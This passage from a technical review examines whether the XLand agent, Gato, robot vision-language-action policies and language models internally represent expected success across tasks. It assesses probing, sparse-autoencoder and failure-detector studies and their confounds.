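The agent's architecture relies on a property that the researchers call value consistency. Under optimal play, the value of a goal with several options is at least as high as the value of its best option alone, because every state that is rewarding under one option is also rewarding under the whole goal.

Suppose the goal is "hold the purple sphere or stand on the orange floor", ten steps remain, and there is no discounting. The agent has the sphere, but an opponent will take it after four steps, so that option alone is worth 4. The agent can reach the orange floor on the fourth step and stay there, so that option alone is worth 7. If it carries the sphere to the floor, it earns a reward on all ten steps, so the whole goal is worth 10, more than either option alone.

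Suppose the agent estimates 4 for the sphere, 7 for the floor and only 5 for the whole goal. The last estimate must be too low, because ignoring the sphere would earn 7. The architecture uses this kind of inconsistency to improve the agent's choices.

### Goal attention step by step

At each moment of play, the network goes through these steps:

1. Image layers and a recurrent network, which has memory, turn everything the agent has observed so far into a list of features. This part of the network doesn't receive the goal.
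2. A small predictor estimates whether each condition named in the goal holds at the moment. It learns from the simulator's own record of which conditions hold.
3. Another small network turns the goal into a list of 256 numbers, the goal embedding. It also does this for each option, as if that option were the whole goal.
4. An attention module uses each embedding, along with the predicted conditions, to pick out the relevant parts of the memory. This produces one set of features for the whole goal and one for each option.
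5. A single value head estimates the return from each set of features, which amounts to asking how much reward would follow if the agent pursued only that option until the end of the episode.
6. The module blends the sets of features, giving much more weight to those with higher estimates, and the policy head chooses an action from the blend.

The weights in the last step grow exponentially with the estimates. A lead of 0.1 makes a weight about 2.7 times as large, and a lead of 1 makes it about 22,000 times as large. With estimates of 4, 7 and 5, almost all the weight goes to the orange floor, and the agent acts as if that floor were its only goal. An extra training loss pulls the estimate for the whole goal towards the higher one.

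Training encourages consistent value estimates but doesn't enforce them. On goals with two or three options, about 90% of the time the trained agent's estimate for the whole goal was at least as high as its highest estimate for any single option.

The internal value head helps choose actions during play, unlike the critic of an ordinary actor-critic agent. This difference matters for the question of goals. The agent also has an ordinary critic, which is used only for training and receives the last reward as an extra input. Another loss keeps the two estimates close.

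The agent compares options, which only makes sense if their estimates use the same units, so its design gives all games a shared output scale and one value reader. The features could still represent value along different directions for different goals, because the reader is a small nonlinear network and the goal embedding has already shaped the features it receives. A task embedding can similarly switch between formats in BRC.

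Replacing goal attention with a simpler network similar to that of Hessel and colleagues lowered the agent's score on its weaker games, measured at the 10th percentile, by about 30%. The replacement removed both the attention to the goal and the comparison of values, so we can't tell how much the value estimates contributed.

### Mapping the agent's internal states

To find out what the agent represents, Stooke and colleagues recorded its features at three places: the output of the memory, the goal embedding and the output of the goal-attention module. They sampled 60 moments from each recorded episode, 180,000 in all. (The main text gives 30,000 episodes and the appendix 3,000, and only the smaller number fits this total.)

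For each place, the researchers fitted a Kohonen network, a method for arranging high-dimensional data on a flat map. The map has 900 units on a disc, and each unit stands for a typical pattern of activity, not a neuron of the agent. Fitting requires no labels. It repeatedly finds the unit whose pattern is closest to a recorded state, then shifts the patterns of that unit and its neighbours on the map towards that state.

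The researchers then chose properties such as "the agent is holding an object" and calculated how often each was true among the states closest to each unit. A simple classifier uses the fraction at a state's unit to predict whether the state has the property. Balanced accuracy is the average of the classifier's accuracy on states with the property and on states without it, so guessing gives 50%. The researchers counted a property as represented if balanced accuracy reached 80%.

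| Property | Finding |
|---|---|
| First half of the episode, or holding an object | In the memory and the goal-attention output, absent from the goal embedding |
| The agent's value estimate is above a threshold | Well represented |
| The goal holds now ("rewarding state") | Clearly represented |
| The goal holds, and the agent has correctly predicted every condition in the option responsible | Very well represented |
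| The agent has correctly predicted every condition in the goal | Not represented in any of the three places |
| One condition still missing, or several | In the goal embedding and the goal-attention output |
| One option in the goal, or several | In the goal embedding, absent from the goal-attention output |

The paper labels the fourth property "rewarding state and knows it". This means only that the predictor from step 2 is right about the conditions currently earning the reward, not that the agent is self-aware. The failure on the full set of conditions suggests that the agent mainly keeps track of the option it is pursuing.

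The result for missing conditions shows that such a classifier can easily succeed for the wrong reason. The goal embedding never receives the screen, so it can't encode how many conditions remain unmet. It can still help predict this number, because a goal with one condition can have at most one unmet. Similarly, some goals, such as not holding a particular cube, are met nearly all the time, so identifying the goal may be enough to predict many rewarding states.

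The researchers also looked for single units that respond to one property. They found units that respond to being early in the episode, a high value estimate, a rewarding state and several missing conditions. Each unit identified its property with a balanced accuracy above 75%.

### Recognising success and predicting it

Stooke and colleagues consider the representation of rewarding states significant because the agent's policy never receives the reward as an input. The agent has to work out from the scene whether the goal holds. Training directly supports this impressive ability, since the simulator gives the predictor information about which conditions hold and the agent receives the goal's logical structure as an input. Combining the two shows whether the goal holds.

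Recognising that a goal holds is also different from expecting it to hold. An agent holding the right sphere is being rewarded even if an opponent is about to take it, while an agent that has just spotted the sphere across an open room may be likely to succeed but has earned nothing yet. The high-value property is closer to expected success, but its label comes from the agent's own estimate rather than the returns that followed, and the paper doesn't report how accurate these estimates are. One could test whether the features predict success by using only moments when the goal does not yet hold, and checking whether the features distinguish those that soon lead to reward from those that don't.

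Three episodes that the researchers describe in detail give some evidence about this:

- In one, the agent is carrying a black pyramid towards an orange floor, which is one of its options. It glimpses a yellow sphere, its estimate for the option "pyramid near yellow sphere" rises sharply, and it takes the pyramid to the sphere instead.
- In another, the agent must reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that never arose in training. It throws objects around until a slab lands against the upper floor. Its value estimate then rises rapidly, before it has climbed up.
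- In the third, the agent must place a purple cube near a black one and a yellow one without bringing those two near each other. After about 50 seconds of rearranging, it finds a layout that works and stops moving the cubes, but its value estimate and internal state still don't look like those of a successful agent.

In the first two episodes, the agent's value estimates rose before any reward, including in an unfamiliar situation. Once the agent had found a solution, the map looked very similar in both episodes, which the researchers associate with a "content" state. This is the closest the paper comes to showing a shared signal across games, but it rests on a visual comparison of two episodes. The third episode is evidence against a single signal that controls behaviour, since the agent stopped at the right moment without a high value estimate. The policy may have relied on the predicted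 conditions instead.

How much the value estimates influence the policy also depends on the goal. When a goal has only one option, the module compares the whole goal with an identical copy of itself, so the comparison can't change the agent's behaviour. Even when there are several options, the agent compares goals it could pursue, not available actions. The paper reports no experiment that measures this influence, but a researcher could add a fixed amount to one option's estimate during play and check whether the agent switches to that option.

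It does report an experiment in which the researchers changed the agent's goal partway through an episode in 500 simple tasks. This never happened in training, but the agent did almost as well as when they also reset its memory at the change. Its behaviour therefore follows the goal it currently receives. We would expect this both from an agent that pursues expected success in general and from one that simply carries out the stated goal.

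### Were the games held out?

The agent had never trained on the games used in this analysis. The test set contained 1,678 combinations of a map and a game, and the researchers excluded from training any game that matched a test game, including those that matched only after the colours of objects were swapped. The final agent earned some reward in every test task that a human could solve, and its median score was 112% of the estimated best.

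However, the paper doesn't report testing the map on games left out when it was fitted. It pools states from all the test games, and a pooled map can succeed without a shared format even more easily than a pooled linear probe can. In the two-feature example, where value is stored as (v, 0) in game A and (0, v) in game B, the map could place one unit near (1, 0) and another near (0, 1) and mark both as high value. The classifier would then work in both games even though they share no value direction.

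The single units are better evidence, because one unit has to cover rewarding states from many games. But a balanced accuracy of 75% could also come from a unit that works perfectly in half of the games and at chance in the rest. The paper doesn't report scores for each game, which would settle this.

The XLand agent would be well suited to the full test because it plays unfamiliar games competently. A researcher could fit a value probe on games about holding and being near things, then test it on games about seeing and standing on things. Even if the probe worked, the result would apply only to games built from the same small set of relations.

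### Later agents

DeepMind's later agent AdA, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), trained in a larger version of XLand. Many of the tasks require experimentation, and AdA's memory carries over between attempts at the same task. This makes AdA a more interesting place to look for a general success signal than its predecessor, but there is no known analysis of whether it has one.

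The closest internal analyses, from 2025 and 2026, do not test for value. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) fits linear probes to a transformer that learned several grid-world tasks from recorded behaviour. The probes identify the current subgoal, with accuracy rising from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a language model that navigates a grid, and finds a rough map of the agent's position and its goal, and plans for the next few moves.

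*XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), a public alternative to XLand, may make the missing experiment easier. It provides generated grid-world tasks with similar goals and rules, and runs at millions of steps per second. In one task, the agent must put a blue pyramid near a purple square, which turns both into a red circle, and then place that circle near a green one. The agent isn't given the goal or the rules, so it can't recognise success by comparing the scene with a stated goal. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version that gives a single reward at the end of the episode if the goal is met, which brings value close to the probability of success. It also calculates the exact sequence of subgoals for every task. A probing study could use these sequences to compare moments with the same number of subgoals left, and so test whether a probe detects more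 than progress through the task.

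## Do generalist agents trained mostly by imitation represent success across tasks?

Unlike the XLand agent, which was built with a value head, a generalist agent that learns by imitation has no value head or critic. It learns to predict a demonstrator's actions from what the demonstrator saw, and training never compares its output with a return. If a probe finds expected success in such an agent and passes the controls described earlier, the agent must have learned to represent it as a by-product of predicting actions.

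Imitation gives an agent a strong reason to represent facts about each task, but a much weaker reason to represent success in a format shared across tasks. For example, a person steering a robot arm reaches down if the arm has dropped a cup, and moves on to the shelf if the cup is still in the gripper. To copy both actions, the network must distinguish the two situations, but it can do so by representing whether the cup is in the gripper, without a single quantity that covers cups, drawers and mazes.

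### Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) describe Gato, a single network trained on 604 tasks with different observations and actions. They converted the data from every task into tokens, small units like the word pieces that language models read, and joined the tokens into one flat sequence. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, learns to continue such sequences, using the same weights for every task. Predicting the next action this way does not require an estimate of reward.

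Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one transformer to play up to 46 Atari games at close to human level. It also learned entirely from recorded play, but its sequences contain rewards. Each moment in a sequence consists of an observation, a return, an action and a reward, in that order (*Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, 2025). The model learns to predict the next return and reward as well as the next action, and these extra predictions are meant to give it better features.

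This agent uses one set of weights to predict the return in every game. Like an actor-critic agent with one value head, it therefore has a single readout for expected return, whatever format its earlier layers use.

The prediction also differs from a critic's estimate because it concerns the returns of the recorded players, not those of the agent's own policy. Suppose an expert earned 20 points from some position and a beginner earned 2. A model trained on both recordings should assign some probability to both returns, however well it plays itself. Another difference is that the return comes before the action in the sequence, so the action can depend on it. Given a return of 20, the model should copy the expert, and given 2, it should copy the beginner. During play, the future return is unknown, so either the designers or the model must supply a value, which then works more like an instruction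 than a forecast.

The Multi-Game Decision Transformer is therefore a poor test of whether imitation alone produces a success signal, because it is explicitly trained to produce one. Gato's training method makes it a better test, but the most detailed evidence comes from robot policies.

### A failure detector tested on new tasks

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Their developers start from a model already trained on images and text, then train it on large collections of robot demonstrations. The closest known experiment to the held-out-game test is in *SAFE*, which trains a failure detector on some robot tasks and tests it on others.

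The experiment covers three VLAs: OpenVLA and π₀-FAST, which write their actions as tokens, and π₀, which produces continuous movements. The researchers ran each policy many times, labelled each attempt a success or a failure, and recorded the features in the policy's last layer, just before it turns them into actions. Three of the settings use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with ten long tasks, such as putting two objects in a basket. A fourth uses the simulator SimplerEnv, and a fifth uses a real robot arm.

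The detector is a small network that reads these features. In one version, it outputs a number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the failure score is the running total. If the outputs over four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.9. Training pushes the score up throughout failed attempts and down throughout successful ones. This training requires only the final outcome of each attempt, not the time at which it started to fail.

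This score is a running total that can never fall, so it is not a value estimate. If a robot drops a cup and then picks it up again, its expected success recovers, but the score stays high. A second version uses a small recurrent network whose score stays between 0 and 1 and can fall.

In LIBERO, a successful attempt ends early and a failed one runs to the time limit, so a detector could score perfectly just by counting steps. The researchers therefore cut every attempt at a task to the length of the shortest one, which removes the simplest form of the time-left confound.

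#### Seen tasks against unseen tasks

The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A task counts as unseen if the detector never trained on attempts at it. The policies tested on LIBERO had also trained on it, so its unseen tasks were new only to the detector, as the held-out-game test requires. The table gives the results for the running-total detector.

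| Policy and setting | Unseen tasks | AUROC on seen tasks | AUROC on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 3 of 10 | 0.727 | 0.735 |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO | 3 of 10 | 0.901 | 0.804 |
| π₀, LIBERO | 3 of 10 | 0.735 | 0.733 |
| A reproduction of π₀, SimplerEnv | 1 of 4 for each robot | 0.895 | 0.848 |
| π₀-FAST, real arm | 3 of 13 | 0.868 | 0.642 |

In simulation, the detector kept most of its accuracy on unseen tasks, averaging 0.780. The best alternative, which measures how close the current features are to those of earlier failures and successes, averaged 0.739. Methods that measured the policy's uncertainty about each action token averaged between 0.54 and 0.62, and methods that measured the variation among ten sampled actions averaged between 0.62 and 0.71. The features therefore contain some information about failure that these measures of uncertainty don't capture.

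The SimplerEnv result is the strongest evidence of transfer. Each robot had only one unseen task, so the detector had to separate successful attempts from failed ones within that task and could not rely on differences in difficulty between tasks. But the tasks are very similar. One of the two robots had to put a carrot on a plate, an eggplant in a basket, a spoon on a towel and one cube on another. A detector that detects when the gripper has missed its object would work in all four.

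The real arm's tasks were more varied and included closing a door, pressing a button and unfolding a cloth. The researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task, so recognising the task could not help here either. The score fell from 0.868 on seen tasks to 0.642 on unseen ones.

The running total could cause part of this drop if the comparison mixes attempts at different tasks. Unfolding the cloth lasts 500 steps and pressing the button 200, so a successful attempt at the first could build up a higher score than a failed attempt at the second. However, the recurrent detector, whose score does not build up, also dropped, from 0.773 to 0.587. Tuning could also cause part of the drop, since the researchers chose the detectors' settings by their performance on the seen tasks.

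The score's level also seems to shift between tasks. The researchers used successful attempts at seen tasks to set an alarm threshold meant to keep false alarms below a chosen rate. On unseen tasks, false alarms exceeded that rate in three of the five settings. A shared value format with a different shift for each game would cause the same problem in the held-out-game test.

#### What the plots show

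*SAFE* also plots the features with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data to two dimensions while trying to keep similar points together. With π₀-FAST on LIBERO, failing attempts from different tasks gather in one region, which the paper calls the "failure zone". In one example, an attempt stays outside this region while it is going well and enters it after the robot drops a pot.

The paper's appendix gives a more mundane explanation for this apparent shared failure signal. On LIBERO, π₀-FAST mostly fails by making unstable movements that leave the arm in a strange position outside the camera's view. Features could cluster because the images look alike, even if the policy has no notion of success.

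The plots for the other policies support this reading. OpenVLA tends to freeze or shake in place when it fails, and its failures form many small clusters instead of one zone. On the real arm, the plots do not clearly separate successes from failures. The researchers suggest that failures in such diverse tasks have no common meaning. A two-dimensional plot can hide structure, and the detector worked on OpenVLA even though its plot showed no single failure zone. Still, the plots and scores are weakest where the tasks differ most, and two Atari games can differ far more than two household tasks.

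One result does resemble an estimate of expected success. On LIBERO, the detector could flag 40% of π₀-FAST's failures after the first step, before anything had gone wrong, so the signal must come from the task or the starting layout. An agent that estimates its chances of success would produce such a signal, but so would one that only recognises a type of task it usually fails.

### How far does recognising the task go?

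Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, ran OpenVLA 50 times on each of the ten LIBERO tasks, and 51.6% of the 500 attempts succeeded. They trained a linear classifier for each time step to predict the final outcome from the policy's features, averaged over the last 40 steps. On 95 held-out attempts, the AUROC was 0.80 across all frames.

The success rate varied from 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% for putting a book in a caddy. A classifier that recognised only the task could rank every attempt by how often that task fails. It would rank the 50 moka-pot attempts, 44 of which failed, as the most likely to fail and the 50 book attempts, 10 of which failed, as the least likely. Ranking attempts this way using all ten published success rates gives an AUROC of about 0.70 for whole attempts.

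The classifier's accuracy was 0.68 over the first 80 steps, which task recognition alone could explain. It reached 0.75 between steps 240 and 319, which suggests that the classifier also detected something about the attempt itself. The overall accuracy of 0.80 is calculated over frames instead of attempts, and late frames come almost entirely from failures, so elapsed time probably contributes to it. Rogers and colleagues compare the classifier with a baseline that uses the time step, but a baseline that uses the task would be at least as informative.

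Two other choices limit the conclusions. The held-out attempts come from the same ten tasks as the training attempts, and a probe pooled across tasks in this way can succeed without any shared format. The features also come from the image tokens at layer 0, the start of the network, where the policy has done little processing, so the probe may mostly detect what is in the image.

#### A feature for failure

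Rogers and colleagues also looked for individual features associated with failure. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 2,048 items, called features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. For each feature, they counted the successes among the 30 attempts in which it was most strongly active.

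Four features had 29 failures among their top 30 attempts. For three of them, all 30 attempts came from the moka-pot task, according to the descriptions. This is weak evidence, because a feature that only recognises that task would average about 26 failures in its top 30. If it ranked the 50 moka-pot attempts at random, it would have 29 or more failures about 3% of the time, so a few such cases among 2,048 features are unsurprising.

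The fourth, feature 480, is more interesting because its top 30 attempts span four tasks. The researchers found that it was highly active when the robot was barely moving near the object it was supposed to handle. In two moka-pot tasks, an automatic description of the feature mentions an arm that approaches the pot without picking it up. In a third task, it mentions a robot holding a mug near an open microwave. The researchers conclude that a feature's meaning can depend on the task, and that these features are better seen as markers of an outcome than as its causes.

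A robot that has stalled next to its target will probably fail in any task that involves moving things. Feature 480 may therefore signal failure in several tasks. But stalling near the target is only a proxy for failure, and it wouldn't predict failure in a game where the best move is often to wait.

#### Comparing the signal with the actual chance of success

The study also estimates the probability of success from individual states, which is the kind of label a good value probe needs. For the held-out failures, the researchers restored saved simulator states, let the policy continue from each one four times with some randomness in its actions, and used the share of continuations that succeeded as the estimate. They then located the point of no return, after which this estimate stays at 10% or lower.

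Before the point of no return, a classifier based on the sparse features separated future failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for one based on the raw activations. Both figures are close to what task recognition alone gives, although they come from a smaller set of attempts. The classifier's predicted failure probability rose gradually as the estimated chance of success fell, but its sudden jumps were uninformative. Of these jumps, 83% came after the point of no return, and the earlier ones did not coincide with larger drops in the chance of success than comparable moments without a jump.

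These estimates are rough because, with only four continuations, a measured success rate of 25% is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 70%. Continuations from late states also tend to fail because time runs out. Even so, this comparison is more informative than a score based only on final outcomes, because it tests whether a signal follows expected success from moment to moment.

### Failure detection without a success signal

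Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, show that a failure detector can work very well by combining ordinary facts. They also used sparse autoencoders, but applied them to each token separately and to deeper layers, such as layer 20 of OpenVLA. They then tried to name each feature from a fixed list of concepts, which describe either the current state, such as "bowl grasped", or the policy's next action, such as "gripper closing next". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature fired, and counted the name only if it also held on new attempts.

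The failure detector uses only the named features. For each, it records whether the feature is active now, how often it was active over three recent periods, and how often it switched on and off. The failure score is a weighted sum of these numbers. If the feature for closing the gripper activates but the feature for "bowl grasped" never does, the score goes up.

Scores from the named features were about as good as scores from a similar detector that reads the full activations.

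| Policy and setting | Full activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Object | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| π₀.₅, four LIBERO tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| π₀.₅, real arm, pot and lid | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| π₀.₅, real arm, stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The results on the real arm are too uncertain to distinguish from chance, probably because an operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. In simulation, the detector typically raised the alarm 10 to 28 steps after an attempt went wrong, while a rule based only on the attempt's length needed 49 to 158 steps, so the detector was not simply measuring elapsed time.

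None of the named concepts is "success" or "expected reward". A researcher who trained a probe on the full activations could easily conclude that the policy represents its chance of success, when the probe is combining information about grippers and bowls. The same could be true of the detector in *SAFE*. It would then transfer between similar tasks because most of them involve reaching, grasping, carrying and releasing.

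The named features transferred to some extent. For OpenVLA, the researchers excluded one task in each group of ten from every stage of fitting, and some features still matched their names on those tasks. A feature for "gripper closing next" that works in a new task is a small example of a shared format, though for an action rather than value. OpenVLA's detection scores do not measure this transfer separately, because the test attempts include both the new task and the nine familiar ones from new starting positions.

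Researchers disagree about how general such features are. Ahmed and colleagues report that an earlier study by Swann and colleagues classed at most one in ten VLA features as general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these low shares partly to averaging all the tokens of a frame before fitting the autoencoder, which mixes the image, the instruction and the coming action. Rogers and colleagues also averaged, though only over image tokens, so their autoencoder may have missed some general features.

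#### Reading and steering can disagree

To test whether the policy uses the named features to choose its movements, Ahmed and colleagues fixed one feature at a high value while the robot moved. In OpenVLA, for 12 of 14 movement concepts, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Other features and random directions had almost no effect.

In π₀.₅, the result was reversed. When the researchers turned up a feature that reliably predicted moves in one direction, those moves fell from 36% of steps to 6%. Directions from ordinary supervised probes were also reversed. The researchers attributed this to how the policy encodes its decisions. Similarly, even if a probe predicts success in every task, steering along its direction might push behaviour the opposite way from what its readings suggest. Experiments that edit a value signal should therefore try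 both signs before concluding anything about what the agent pursues.

The study also shows that a probe can score fairly well on an untrained policy, because the network still receives the image and the robot's joint positions. On the real arm, linear probes on an untrained copy of π₀.₅ identified the task's concepts with a median AUROC of 0.87 in the part of the network that processes images and text, compared with 0.998 after training. In the part that produces actions, the untrained copy was at chance, with an AUROC of 0.51. Success probes on image features, including those of Rogers and colleagues, therefore need to be compared with probes on an untrained network. Probes closer to the actions are less affected by this problem.

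Gato would allow a harder test than any of these robot studies because its tasks vary in both observations and actions. A researcher could train a success probe on robot tasks and apply it to tasks that involve no grasping. The probe could not rely on missed grasps or stalled arms in those tasks, so accurate predictions would be much stronger evidence of a shared format.

### "Value neurons" in language models

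Language models also learn mostly by imitation, in their case of text, and Xu and colleagues looked for a success signal in several of them, including some further trained with rewards for correct answers. Their probe for correct answers is a small two-layer network that learns with the same bootstrapping that critics use. They removed the probe's inputs in groups, starting with those that had the smallest weights, and it predicted about as well with less than 1% of them. They call the remaining entries "value neurons". As described earlier, the positions of these neurons overlap across datasets, and switching them off harms reasoning. The positions also overlap between two models trained from the same base model. But before the model starts to answer, the signal is modest. The average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for simply using the length of the question, and in the smallest model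 question length did better on both benchmarks. The 0.67 is also somewhat generous, because the researchers used the best-performing number of neurons in each case. Much of the early signal may therefore reflect how hard the question looks, just as a robot probe can score well by recognising a hard task. Near the end of the answer, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8, although by then the probe can draw on the answer itself. To further test whether the value neurons merely had unusual activity, the researchers switched off four other sets of neurons known for extreme or disruptive activity. This lowered accuracy by at most 11.4 points, less than switching off the value neurons did on any of the three benchmarks. Unusual activity is therefore a less likely explanation, but shared positions still do not establish a shared direction.
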